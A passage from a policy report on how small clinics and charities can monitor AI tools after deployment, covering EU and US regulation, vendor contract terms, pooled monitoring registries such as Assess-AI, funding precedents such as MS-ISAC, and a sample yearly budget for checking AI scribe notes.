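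The deployer's monitoring duty also depends heavily on the vendor's instructions. Article 13 of the Act requires these to include any necessary maintenance measures and how often to carry them out. A careful vendor might tell a firm to compare 20 of the system's rankings with a recruiter's every quarter. An instruction to "review outputs regularly" would be too vague, because the firm could claim to follow it without learning anything.

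None of this affects small deployers much yet, because the EU has postponed most of it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the main high-risk rules, including Article 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The postponement doesn't mention Article 72, which is in a different chapter and so has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it can have little practical effect before the later dates, because the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements the provider is supposed to monitor don't apply until then.

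Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a vendor puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers it only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The vendor can also sell new copies of the same model under this exception, so a firm that buys a recruitment tool in 2028 could be using one that the Act requires nobody to monitor. The rule also gives the vendor a reason to avoid major improvements, or to describe them as minor.

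The Act gives small companies some relief, but most of it is for those that supply AI:

- Small and medium-sized providers, generally those with fewer than 250 staff, can use a simplified form for their technical documentation.
- They can also follow a simplified version of the quality management rules, unless they have partner or linked companies. The original Act offered this only to microenterprises, generally those with fewer than 10 staff, and the Omnibus extended it to all small and medium-sized providers.
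- Authorities must consider a small company's economic viability when they set penalties.

Lower maximum fines are the main relief that also helps small deployers. For a breach of Article 26, a small company can be fined at most €15 million or 3% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €500,000 would face at most €15,000. A charity counts as a small enterprise only if it carries on an economic activity, such as selling services. The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff. Deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission has to write guidelines on Article 26 that pay particular attention to small firms. If these include examples a manager can follow, they could help more than the lower fines or the softer training duty.

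The Act also covers free services. Its definition of a provider, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, includes companies that supply a system "for payment or free of charge", so Cass would have been one. But the duties above would have applied only if Tessa counted as high-risk, which would probably have depended on whether it was a medical device.

Liability may push European vendors to maintain their products more than the AI Act does. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for injury caused by an update it controlled or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety, and it can't remove this liability by contract. An injured person still has to prove the defect and the harm, though courts can ease that burden in technically difficult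 cases. A clinic without records of which version it was using would have little evidence to offer the court.

### United States rules

The US has no equivalent of the AI Act. Conteh and colleagues describe federal oversight as fragmented, with no single body responsible for a hospital's AI from approval to withdrawal. They identify post-market surveillance as one of four critical gaps.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device, and it lets manufacturers get approval for future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This is clearly better for a small clinic than silent updates, because someone outside the company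 has at least looked at how the company will test the changes. However, the plan is optional, and it doesn't detect drift in a product that hasn't changed.

In September 2025, the FDA also asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Manufacturers already have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too, but doctors' offices don't have to, so the FDA is likely to hear less from small practices. AI scribes usually fall outside these rules because vendors don't market them as medical devices.

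A federal rule called HTI-1 requires suppliers of certified electronic health record systems to disclose information about the predictive tools they provide, including what data a tool was trained on, how the developer tested it, and how often anyone checks and updates it. A small clinic could learn a lot from this without doing any analysis. But the rule doesn't require suppliers to carry out those checks, and it generally doesn't cover an AI scribe that a clinic buys separately. In December 2025 the federal health IT office proposed dropping these disclosures, so a clinic should find out whether they still apply before relying on them.

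Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, covered AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. It excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from writing a risk programme and doing their own impact assessments. To qualify, they had to use the system as the developer intended, not train it on their own data, and pass on the developer's impact assessment to consumers. They still had to tell people about the AI and take reasonable care to avoid discrimination.

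This fits the cheapest-preventer argument better than the EU's approach does, because it leaves the paperwork with the developer, who can do it once for everyone. But a developer's assessment can't cover the small firm's own applicants or patients. Lawmakers postponed the law from February to the end of June 2026 to allow time for further changes, so a firm in Colorado should check the current text before counting on the exemption.

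### How many approved tools have a monitoring plan

A review of the approval documents of 692 AI devices found that 9.0%, or about 62, contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. Dolin and colleagues cite this review when they write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools "include a post-deployment surveillance plan". The difference between a study and a plan makes the 9% figure, which people often cite to show that vendors neglect monitoring, less clear than it sounds.

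The 9% includes only devices whose documents describe a prospective study, which is more demanding than a plan. A manufacturer that reviews complaints every month and retests its model every quarter has a plan, but that alone wouldn't count. Manufacturers may also have plans that they left out of those documents. The share of devices with some kind of monitoring is therefore probably well above 9%. The share with good monitoring could be above or below 9%, since a company can promise a study and never finish it.

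The same review also found that fewer than half of the approvals gave detailed results from performance studies, and only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in them. These findings may matter more to a small buyer, because a clinic usually can't tell from the approval documents whether the manufacturer tested the device on patients like its own.

Newer figures suggest the evidence is still thin. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three devices for clinical effectiveness. These figures concern whether the devices help patients, so they don't update the 9%, but they suggest that a clinic shouldn't treat FDA clearance as proof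 that someone has measured how a device performs in ordinary use.

### Contract terms

Where the law imposes no duty, the contract has to. Five terms matter most for upkeep:

| Term | What a small deployer should ask for | What it could have done for NEDA |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of updates | Thirty days' warning of any change to how the system produces answers, and a visible version number | Revealed the generative feature before it went live |
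| Access to logs | Copies of outputs, and of staff corrections if there are any | Let staff search Tessa's answers for words like "calories" |
| Audit rights | The vendor's own test results after each major update, and permission to run tests | Shown whether anyone had tested the new answers with eating disorders in mind |
| Liability | A cap high enough to matter, with no cap for serious negligence | Given Cass a financial reason to ask first |
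| Exit support | Notice before the service ends, and export of notes, templates and logs | Preserved the evidence of what Tessa had told people |

The most useful of these duties is probably giving notice of updates, because the deployer then knows when to check. A clinic that knows the scribe will change on 1 March can replay its test recordings on 2 March. Without notice, it has to test all the time or risk missing a change. The notice should describe the change in terms a manager can understand. "Enhanced question and answer feature" sounds unobjectionable, but "Tessa will now write its own answers" would have prompted the customer to call with questions.

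A right to audit the vendor helps a large hospital, which can send in a data scientist, but is of little use to a charity with nobody to send. The charity would benefit more if the vendor reported, in two pages after each update, what it had tested, on whom and with what results.

Liability caps tend to work against small customers. Software vendors commonly cap their liability to a customer at the fees it paid over the previous year. A clinic that pays £100 a month could then recover at most £1,200, which might not cover one day of a lawyer's time. NEDA paid nothing, so such a cap would have been zero. The cap limits only what the customer can claim, and an injured patient may still be able to sue the vendor directly. In the UK, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. But the patient can also sue the clinic, which may be unable to recover the money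 from the vendor.

Small buyers seldom get any of these terms, because negotiating them costs more than the contract is worth. If a vendor's lawyer charges £250 an hour and works for two hours on a clinic's requests, the vendor spends five months of that clinic's fees. It makes more sense for the vendor to offer everyone the same terms and let the few who object go elsewhere. A hospital group that spends £500,000 a year can insist on changes, and sometimes its smaller neighbours benefit, because it's simpler for the vendor to send the same update notice to every customer. The neighbours are less likely to get a better liability cap, which the vendor can easily grant to one customer and not another.

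The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with most of the companies that supply its models and components, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. Deployers are not guaranteed a written agreement with the provider, so they get the instructions for use and whatever else they can negotiate.

### Whether heavier duties would price out small customers

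The obvious objection to all this is that vendors will raise their prices. Most of the duties are fixed costs for the vendor, so

price rise per customer = yearly cost of the duty ÷ number of customers.

If a new duty costs £300,000 a year, a vendor with 3,000 customers has to charge each of them another £100 a year to cover it, while a vendor with 100 customers has to charge each another £3,000 and may well leave the market. Heavy duties could therefore drive out small vendors, including those that make products for charities or for speakers of less common languages. The remaining vendors would face less competition and could raise prices more easily.

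There is some reason to worry that giving vendors more duties would raise prices for small clinics. Färnqvist and colleagues suspect that costly EU device rules helped push cancer apps out of the app stores. The Omnibus says that the AI Act's compliance burden was "heavier than expected", and gives the risk of higher costs as a reason for the delay. Neither source shows how much vendors would raise prices for small clinics, and good measurements are hard to find.

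Free products are the hardest case. If Cass had needed to pay for a full monitoring programme, it might not have offered Tessa to NEDA. That would have been a loss if the original version worked as well as its trial suggested, because people who contacted NEDA's helpline could wait up to seven days for a response.

But leaving the duty with the deployer doesn't remove the cost. If a clinic manager who earns £20 an hour spends 25 hours checking an update, the check uses £500 worth of time. A £100 price rise that made most of that work unnecessary would cost the clinic less than the time it saved. For a clinic that would never have checked, the price rise is a new expense, but it pays for protection that its patients would otherwise lack.

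The strength of the objection depends on which duties the law imposes. Update notices, version numbers, a summary of test results and warnings about known errors cost little to provide, because the vendor needs most of this information to run its product. Even a company that gives its chatbot away can afford to email them to users. There is a strong case for requiring every vendor to provide them, whatever its size and whether or not the law calls the system high-risk.

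Continuous monitoring with expert labels is much more expensive, so the objection is a serious one here. It seems reasonable to require it only where a mistake could seriously hurt someone, and to let small vendors buy the work from a specialist. The EU has instead made compliance simpler for small vendors in general. This keeps more of them in business, but a small clinic that buys from a small vendor could get less detailed documentation than a hospital that buys from a large one. The Act still requires small providers to meet the same level of protection, but a three-doctor clinic has no practical way to find out whether they do.

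## Can small organisations share the work of monitoring?

A three-doctor practice can't tell on its own whether its vendor's test results are sound, but 40 practices together might be able to. Suppose 40 practices use the same AI scribe and each produces 40 notes a week. Together they produce 1,600 notes a week, so in just under two weeks they have the 3,000 needed to check for serious errors as rare as one in 1,000. A single practice would need 75 weeks to collect that many. Reading the notes still takes about 500 hours in total, or 12.5 hours per practice.

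In shared monitoring, one body monitors for many deployers or the deployers pool their data. This helps even more when a vendor's update goes wrong, because the same fault reaches every clinic. If an update doubled the error rate everywhere from 5% to 10%, 40 clinics would have a good chance of noticing after reading about 150 notes between them. Each clinic would read about four notes, which takes 40 minutes, instead of spending 25 hours alone. Pooling also lets clinics check small groups of patients. If one note in 20 concerns a patient with limited English, a single clinic would take 75 weeks to collect 150 such notes, while the 40 clinics together would take less than two.

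These figures are somewhat optimistic. They assume that every clinic uses the same version of the same scribe. If the clinics were split evenly among four products, each group of 10 would need seven and a half weeks to write 3,000 notes. Notes from one clinic also tend to resemble each other, since the same few doctors appear in all of them, so they carry less information than notes from many different clinics. Statisticians allow for this with

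effective number of notes = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where n is the total number of notes, m is the number from each clinic, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between errors in notes from the same clinic. With 75 notes from each clinic and a ρ of only 0.01, 3,000 notes are worth about 1,700. The clinics could then rule out a serious error rate above roughly one in 575.

### Faults at a single clinic

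Now suppose that errors double at only one of the 40 clinics, perhaps because somebody edited its note template. The pooled error rate becomes

(39 × 5% + 1 × 10%) ÷ 40 = 5.125%.

In a typical week the group would have 82 faulty notes instead of 80, and that total varies by about nine from week to week by chance. Detecting such a small rise in the pooled rate would take about 190,000 notes, more than the 40 clinics write in two years. Meanwhile, patients at the affected clinic face twice the usual risk of a faulty note.

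Someone therefore has to examine each clinic's results separately, and pooling saves much less work here. The affected clinic still needs someone to read roughly 150 of its own notes. The pool does give it a normal error rate for comparison, so it doesn't have to estimate one from hundreds of its older notes. But the pooled rate may be a poor guide for a clinic whose patients are unusual, for instance because many are hard of hearing.

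Testing 40 clinics separately also produces false alarms, about two per round if each test has a 5% chance of one. The group can reduce these by reading a second sample wherever the first looks bad. Both samples would give a false alarm at the same clinic only about once in 10 rounds, but the two tests together would catch a real doubling 64% of the time, down from 80%.

### Comparing sites through a registry

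The closest existing example of this is Assess-AI, a registry that the American College of Radiology, the professional body for US radiologists, launched in November 2024. It covers AI that reads medical images. The American College of Radiology (2026) lists 12 supported uses, including the detection of brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and broken necks. As Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, explain, the process works roughly like this:

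1. A practice installs the College's software, which sends the registry the AI's result, the radiologist's report and some details of the scan, after the practice has removed information that identifies the patient.
2. A language model reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding. The answer serves as the label.
3. The registry calculates how often the AI agrees with the label, and compares the practice with similar sites and with the national figures.
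4. Where the two disagree, someone at the practice can open the original scan and work out which was right.

According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess AI Report User Guide*, the results are reported separately for each facility and each algorithm and updated monthly. A practice can also filter them by scanner and software version. If agreement fell after a scanner upgrade, the manager could check whether it fell only on that scanner.

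Radiologists write reports anyway, so the labels take little extra work. AI scribes have no equivalent source of labels, because the draft note is usually the only written account of the consultation. The closest substitute is the doctor's corrections to the draft, which become unreliable if doctors stop reading carefully.

High agreement with the radiologist also doesn't mean that a tool is accurate. If 5% of scans show bleeding, a tool that never flagged any would agree with 95% of the reports. And if radiologists start to follow the AI without looking closely at the scans, agreement rises even though care gets worse.

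The language model makes mistakes too, which is why the College calls its answers "surrogate ground truth". *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, 2025) used nine language models to look for brain bleeds in the reports of 29,766 head scans. The best had an AUC of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Newer models may well do better. Mistakes do limited damage to comparisons over time if their rate stays steady. For example, if 5% of the labels are wrong at random and the AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, its agreement with the labels falls from 90.5% to 86%. Comparisons can mislead if the language model changes, or if it misreads the style of one practice's radiologists more often than others'.

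Many small practices can afford the price. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* lists a fee of $1,500 for an organisation with up to five radiologists and up to five imaging locations, and $12,500 for one with more than 55 of each, plus $500 to register. The College doesn't state there how often the fee is due. Before registration, a lone radiologist would pay $1,500 and a group of 100 would pay no more than $125 each. The smallest members therefore pay the most per person, though far less than they would for their own analyst.

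Coombs and colleagues write that staff time is concentrated at the start and around events like scanner upgrades. That is plausible, but two of the three work for the College, and they don't say how many hours the work takes. Someone also has to connect the registry's software to the practice's image archive and reporting system, which is hard without IT staff.

Small practices seem to have been slow to join the registry. Dana Smetherman, the College's chief executive, says in Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* that small and rural practices should have the same access as large ones. At the time of the article, four health systems were fully live in the registry, and dozens more were signing contracts or setting up. The College's companion programme, which recognises facilities with good AI procedures, had 22 health systems covering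 965 facilities. That is about 44 facilities per system, so these were not under-resourced organisations.

### Help from a hub

Some small organisations need help with the work more than a dashboard. The Health AI Partnership, which is linked to Duke University's health innovation institute, runs a Practice Network for organisations that treat people with little money or insurance. Healthcare IT News' *5 under-resourced health centers tackle AI’s challenges together* describes its first group, five health centres introducing AI scribes, a model for missed appointments, a sepsis warning and an eye-screening tool for diabetes. The centres received guidance, mentors and help with installation, and met regularly to work through each other's problems.

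OCHIN, a nonprofit that supplies health record systems and other technology to community clinics, does similar work on a larger scale. The US government has funded its network for health centres for 13 years, according to OCHIN (2025). One member, Signature Health, began testing an AI scribe with primary care clinicians in 2023, added a competing product in July 2025, and was still expanding both in 2026. OCHIN helped connect the scribes to the record system and passed on what other members had learned (OCHIN, 2026). A clinic choosing between the two products could save weeks by asking Signature Health which one its doctors preferred.

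Even informal arrangements can help. The Massachusetts League of Community Health Centers asks members to include its staff in their meetings with AI vendors, so that it can pass on what it learns. The Iowa Primary Care Association provides shared services to 14 health centres, as its leaders explain in CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026). A group of that size is small for statistical analysis, but large enough to find out that a vendor has changed its product without telling anyone.

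The published accounts mostly cover choosing and installing AI, with much less on checks in the third year of use. Advice is also of limited use to organisations without the staff to follow it. The Center for Care Innovations, a nonprofit that supports clinics for low-income patients, passes on the view that most organisations don't need a dedicated AI team and can train existing IT, legal and compliance staff instead. A three-doctor practice may not have any of those staff.

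### Independent tests and hospital platforms

An independent body could test a product once and publish the result for everyone. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings together health systems, technology companies and other organisations to set standards for medical AI. Gamble (2025), in *CHAI, NACHC Advocate for Safe AI Adoption In Community Health Centers*, reports that CHAI joined the health centres' national association in a plan that includes a certification programme for AI tools. Certification would spare a clinic much of the work of judging a vendor's claims. But a certificate applies to the version tested, so it helps clinics choose a product but hardly counts as monitoring unless the body repeats the tests after major updates.

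Leeds Teaching Hospitals in England has tried the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS), a platform from the company Newton's Tree that monitors several vendors' tools as they run. "Federated" means that each hospital analyses its data on its own computers and shares only the results. In Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*, Haris Shuaib, the chief executive of Newton's Tree, reports that measures appeared within 20 seconds of the AI's output and that radiologists regularly compared their own readings with it. The pilot also revealed recurring faults in the images, which staff could then correct at the source.

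Shuaib adds that clinicians at one site accepted the AI's output with too little scrutiny. A pooled average would hide a local problem like this. It is also hard to establish, because high agreement with the AI could mean that the AI was better suited to that site's patients. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, describe their work as an "in silico" feasibility study, meaning that it was done on a computer and not in live care. There is therefore reason to think the platform works technically, but no good evidence yet that it makes patients safer.

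### Incident reports and the FDA contract

A clinic can contribute to shared monitoring by reporting things that go wrong, without collecting any data in advance. ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972, and in August 2026 it added a way to report problems with AI. Its experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and issue public warnings if there is a wider risk. A practice manager who finds that an allergy is missing from a note could send a report in less time than it takes to read two or three notes.

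Error reports can reveal that a type of error exists, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many notes the reporting clinics wrote or how many errors they missed. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, 31% had seen an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading in the past year, and 9%, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The 35% who weren't sure whether they had seen a wrong output may be more telling, since most respondents were managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, and people who don't recognise an error won't report it.

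ECRI also has an FDA contract to help develop a more systematic way of measuring how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. When its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced it on 18 November 2026, he was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable or value for the contract (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI (2026) formally announced the award on 3 December. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that hospitals can join an advisory group until March 2027 and that 12 months of data will feed public dashboards. If those 12 months start when recruitment ends, complete results won't arrive before spring 2028.

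Yesil calls this a nationwide surveillance system, while Schabacker describes it more modestly as a framework that hospitals will help to build. Either way, it is unlikely to help small clinics much soon, because the contract concerns hospitals and medical devices, and most AI scribes don't count as devices. Public dashboards could still help a small hospital that uses the same imaging tool as a large one, if the dashboards show results by type of site.

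### Which of these services still operate

Shared services can fade away quietly, so the date of the last activity matters:

| Service | Who pays | Who takes part | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess-AI | Members | Four health systems at an early count, with dozens joining | New technical paper in 2026 |
| Health AI Partnership | Foundation grants | Five health centres in the first group | Joint webinar series in August 2026 |
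| OCHIN's health centre network | US government | Health centres across the country | Help with a member's scribes, described in July 2026 |
| CHAI | Member organisations | Health systems, associations and companies | Interview with a member in April 2026 |
| FAMOS | Unclear | Leeds, with other NHS trusts invited to adopt it | Study published in September 2026 |
| ECRI's reporting network | ECRI, at no charge to those who report | Anyone working in health care | AI reports since August 2026 |

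The Center for Care Innovations' *AI in Action* (2026) includes a webinar that the Health AI Partnership runs with other networks. This shows that the partnership is active, but gives little indication of whether its Practice Network has taken on more health centres. Evidence that any of these services has prevented harm to patients is hard to find.

All of them serve health care. Charities in other fields could share something simpler, such as test questions, because many of them give advice about the same rules. If 50 advice charities use chatbots, one experienced adviser could write 30 questions each spring when benefit rates change, and every charity could test its own chatbot with them. Small firms may find sharing harder. Two recruitment agencies that screen applicants with the same AI tool, for example, are competitors, and neither will be keen to tell the other that its screening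 went wrong.

### Privacy and consistent counting

Pooling notes from 40 clinics creates a large collection of private medical conversations, so the clinics first have to decide how much to share. For Assess-AI, the date of the scan is the only protected health information a site has to send, and sites can preview everything before it leaves. This is manageable because radiology reports are short and fairly standard. A consultation with a family doctor is much harder to make anonymous. A patient who mentions her husband's job and her daughter's school may be easy to identify in a small town, even with her name removed.

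The clinics don't need to share notes for most of the calculations above. Each could report only that it read 20 notes written by version 4.2 of the scribe and found two errors, neither serious. This also helps clinics that worry about giving others written evidence of their mistakes.

The weakness of sharing only counts is that one reader may record an error where another sees a harmless paraphrase. When Fox and colleagues varied the strictness of their standard, the share of AI-written notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%. Pooled counts from 40 clinics could easily reflect how strict the 40 readers are. One remedy is for every reader to score the same 10 invented consultations before starting, which takes each of them under two hours and shows the group whose counts need adjusting.

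### Free-riding and conflicts of interest

Each clinic has a reason to leave the reading to the others. If one of the 40 clinics skips its four notes, the group reads 156 instead of 160, and that clinic still hears about any bad update the group finds. If half the clinics do the same, the rest have to read twice as many notes or accept a weaker test.

A shared service can discourage free-riding by giving something only to those who contribute. Assess-AI does this automatically, since a site that sends no data gets no report about itself. Recognition may also help. Coombs and colleagues list contributing to the registry among the criteria for the College's recognition programme. *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the College plans to turn that programme into formal accreditation, and that council approval is expected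 in spring 2027. If insurers or patients come to expect accreditation, sites that stay out will be at a disadvantage. But it would be wrong to withhold warnings about dangerous errors from non-members, because their patients could be harmed. It seems better to publish the warnings and reserve the site-by-site reports for contributors.

Money from vendors brings a different problem, because a project sponsored by a vendor would not be the best place to learn that the vendor's own product had got worse. *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that 12 US health systems formed a consortium in August 2026 with Aidoc, a company that sells diagnostic AI, to improve diagnosis and share lessons about evidence and governance. *NACHC, eClinicalWorks Partner to Advance AI at Community Health Centers* (Healthcare Innovation) describes a partnership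 between the centres' national association and eClinicalWorks, a record-system vendor that serves 850 of America's 1,512 community health centres. The partnership includes support for an annual survey of the centres. Both arrangements could still produce useful information that nobody else would pay for.

The usual safeguards are that the vendor has no say in which tests are run and cannot delay the results. It also helps if several competing vendors pay for the service, because no single vendor can then threaten to end it by withdrawing its funding.

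### Someone at the clinic has to act

An outside body can tell a clinic that its AI scribe has begun to leave out allergies, but it can't switch the scribe off, correct the notes already in the record or phone the patients. Under the privacy rules, the Assess-AI registry holds no names, so only the site can trace a doubtful result back to a patient.

Schabacker asked hospitals, "Who has the authority?" Someone needs the power to override the AI immediately, someone to suspend it, and someone to decide that it is safe to use again. In a three-doctor practice, one person could hold all three powers, with a deputy to cover holidays. In its new guidance for imaging AI, the College also tells practices to define in advance when they will stop using a tool.

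Alerts also take staff time. In a group of 40 clinics that gets two false alarms per round, someone will occasionally spend 25 hours reading notes and find no problem. A manager who has been through that once may ignore the next alert, so the hub should probably do the second reading itself and contact the clinic only if the problem persists.

### Two precedents for public funding

The United States faced a similar problem when it wanted small practices to replace paper records with electronic ones. From 2010, a network of 62 federally funded Regional Extension Centers helped them choose, install and learn to use a system. Paige Nong, whose research found that richer hospitals test their AI more, told the Association of Health Care Journalists that these centres could be a model for technical help with AI.

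The extension-centre model fits the first year of an AI system well. A local adviser who has set up 30 AI scribes will spot a bad template faster than a doctor who has set up one. But the centres had done most of their job once a practice was using electronic records properly, whereas an AI system needs checks for as long as it is in use. Extension centres for AI would therefore need permanent funding, or would have to leave practices with a routine they could keep up alone.

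The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which helps state and local governments defend their computers, is a better guide to what happens over the long run. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs it. Members share data about attacks and receive warnings. Many are small towns, school districts and library systems that, like a three-doctor clinic, have little or no security staff. Federal support began in 2005 and made membership free, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026).

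That support ended on 30 September 2025, and the centre began charging fees. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) quotes the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, as saying it was "putting the power directly into the hands" of state and local partners. StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model After Federal Funding* (2026) reports that 11 states had agreed to buy statewide memberships by February 2026. By June, 15 states had memberships covering all their local governments.

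MS-ISAC's membership fell from 18,574 organisations to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, a loss of about 70%, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left because it judged that the service wasn't worth the fee, so some of the loss was not due to an inability to pay. MS-ISAC subsidises 254 of the 1,592 members in its smallest budget class, those with annual budgets below $25 million.

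Shared services have high fixed costs, so they become more expensive for the remaining members when others leave. Help Net Security's *CISA says it will fill the gap* puts the cost of the services at more than $1 million a month. Split equally, $12 million a year would come to about $650 for each original member, or about $2,100 for each remaining member. Actual fees depend on a member's size, and the centre has cut staff and automated some tasks to save money.

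Its chief executive, John Gilligan, says the quality of its threat information hasn't suffered, and its main data sources had shrunk only slightly by June. That may not last, since the centre had just begun to remove thousands of governments that had neither paid nor cancelled. But its experience so far suggests that a pool can lose most of its small members and still work for the large ones. An AI registry could likewise keep producing national figures that look as reliable as before, even after the clinics that needed it most had stopped taking part.

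### Who could pay

Each of the possible funders has a reason to pay and a way of letting the members down:

| Who pays | Why it could work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Members | They can leave if the service is poor, which keeps it useful | The poorest leave first, and fees rise for the rest |
| Vendors | They can spread the cost over all their customers | They may steer the tests away from their own weak points |
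| Insurers | Fewer injuries mean fewer claims | Clinics may hide errors from the company that sets their premiums |
| The state | It can include organisations that can't pay | A new government or a tight budget can end it within months |

Insurers are the least tested of these for AI, but there is a somewhat encouraging precedent in cybersecurity. According to Cybersecurity Dive, insurers consider membership of a sharing centre when they offer cyber cover to local governments. A medical insurer could offer a discount to clinics that join a monitoring group. To set the discount sensibly, the insurer would need to know how many injuries monitoring prevents, and nobody has measured that.

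The state seems the best funder for the fixed costs of a shared monitoring service for under-resourced organisations. Ideally, it would commit for several years, and members that can afford a small fee would pay one. The fee would give the service some income if the grant ended, and would show whether members valued it. Vendors could contribute through a levy on sales, with an independent body spending the proceeds.

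Even generous funding of this kind leaves part of the bill with the clinic. If F is the yearly cost of the hub, N the number of members and L the value of the work that each clinic has to do itself, then

cost per clinic = F ÷ N + L.

If a shared monitoring hub costs £100,000 a year, each clinic's share is £2,500 with 40 members and £250 with 400. But if each clinic's manager spends two hours a month sampling notes and handling alerts, at £20 an hour, that time costs the clinic £480 a year however many clinics join. In the larger group, this is nearly twice the clinic's share of the hub, so a grant that pays only for the hub could leave the clinic without enough staff time to read the monthly report.

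## What should an organisation with little money do before and after it deploys AI?

Even with a good vendor and a well-run hub, the organisation that uses the AI still needs roughly the following:

- A list of the AI tools in use, including features that arrived inside other software, with the date of the last check on each.
- A named owner for each tool, with a deputy and paid time for the work.
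- A small, regular sample of cases that somebody compares with what really happened.
- A simple way for staff and for patients or clients to report errors.
- A fallback that people have tried, such as typed notes or a phone number.
- Someone with the authority to switch the tool off the same day.

Patients were in the room and can report errors, but they are easy to overlook. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes making these errors. A clinic could print a note on each visit summary saying that a computer helped write it, with a phone number for reporting mistakes. Patients with limited English are probably the least likely to call, so a lack of reports from them is weak evidence that their records are correct.

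Large hospitals aim to do much more. *Monitor for value*, a playbook from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), describes a "minimum monitoring stack" that includes daily checks of incoming data, results broken down by race, gender, age and language, and a safety board of senior managers. A small clinic can follow the playbook in naming a steward and adopt its sequence for a failing tool (pause, recalibrate, retire), though only the vendor can recalibrate a subscription product.

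An organisation can do some of the cheapest safety work before it buys a product. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, gave seven scribes the same eight recorded consultations, with actors as patients. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six across the products. The scribes typically made no errors in a simple headache consultation and five in one about a rash with an uncertain diagnosis, so a buyer would have learned very little from a demonstration with an easy case. Those products date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well be better. Still, the clinic should try its difficult test recordings before it signs a contract, as well as after updates.

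### A year's budget for a five-clinician clinic

Suppose five clinicians each see 20 patients a day for 220 days a year, and an AI scribe drafts all 22,000 notes. The main task is to check 20 notes a month at 10 minutes each, which takes 40 hours a year. The other hours in this budget are rough guesses:

| Task | Who does it | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compare 20 notes a month with the consultations | Clinicians | 40 |
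| Replay the test recordings after updates, four times a year | A clinician | 8 |
| Read the error reports and discuss them with staff | Manager | 12 |
| Update the list of tools and check who has access | Manager | 4 |
| Organise a morning without the scribe | Manager | 2 |
| Total | | 66 |

If a clinician's hour is worth £80 and the manager's £20, this comes to £4,200 a year, or £70 a month per clinician. Little of that has to be paid in cash. The clinic mostly gives up appointments, about 190 a year if each takes 15 minutes, or just under 1% of the total. DiMe suggests adding 15–25% to cost estimates for unforeseen problems, which would bring the plan to about 80 hours.

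The 66 hours come to about 11 seconds for each of the 22,000 notes, but the clinic can't assume that the scribe saves even that much. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a randomised trial of two scribes in which measures of burnout improved but the effect on time was mixed. The clinic could measure the saving by timing its notes for a week before it buys the scribe and for another week afterwards.

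The checks can be cheaper if clinicians review their own notes while they still remember the visit. Doctors at the University of California, Davis did this in the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, typically within four hours. Entering the result took a median of 38 seconds, not counting the reading. If the whole check took three minutes, checking 20 notes a month would take an hour. But a doctor who forgot a detail when signing the note may well forget it again. People also tire of the task. Doctors in the pilot were asked to check 20 notes each, but they checked a median of 11 despite regular reminders.

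A clinic that audits a sample of its AI scribe's notes still needs doctors to review every note themselves. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a medical group whose clinicians audited random notes of their own, but considered the scribe safe only as long as someone examined each note before submitting it.

### What 20 notes a month can and can't show

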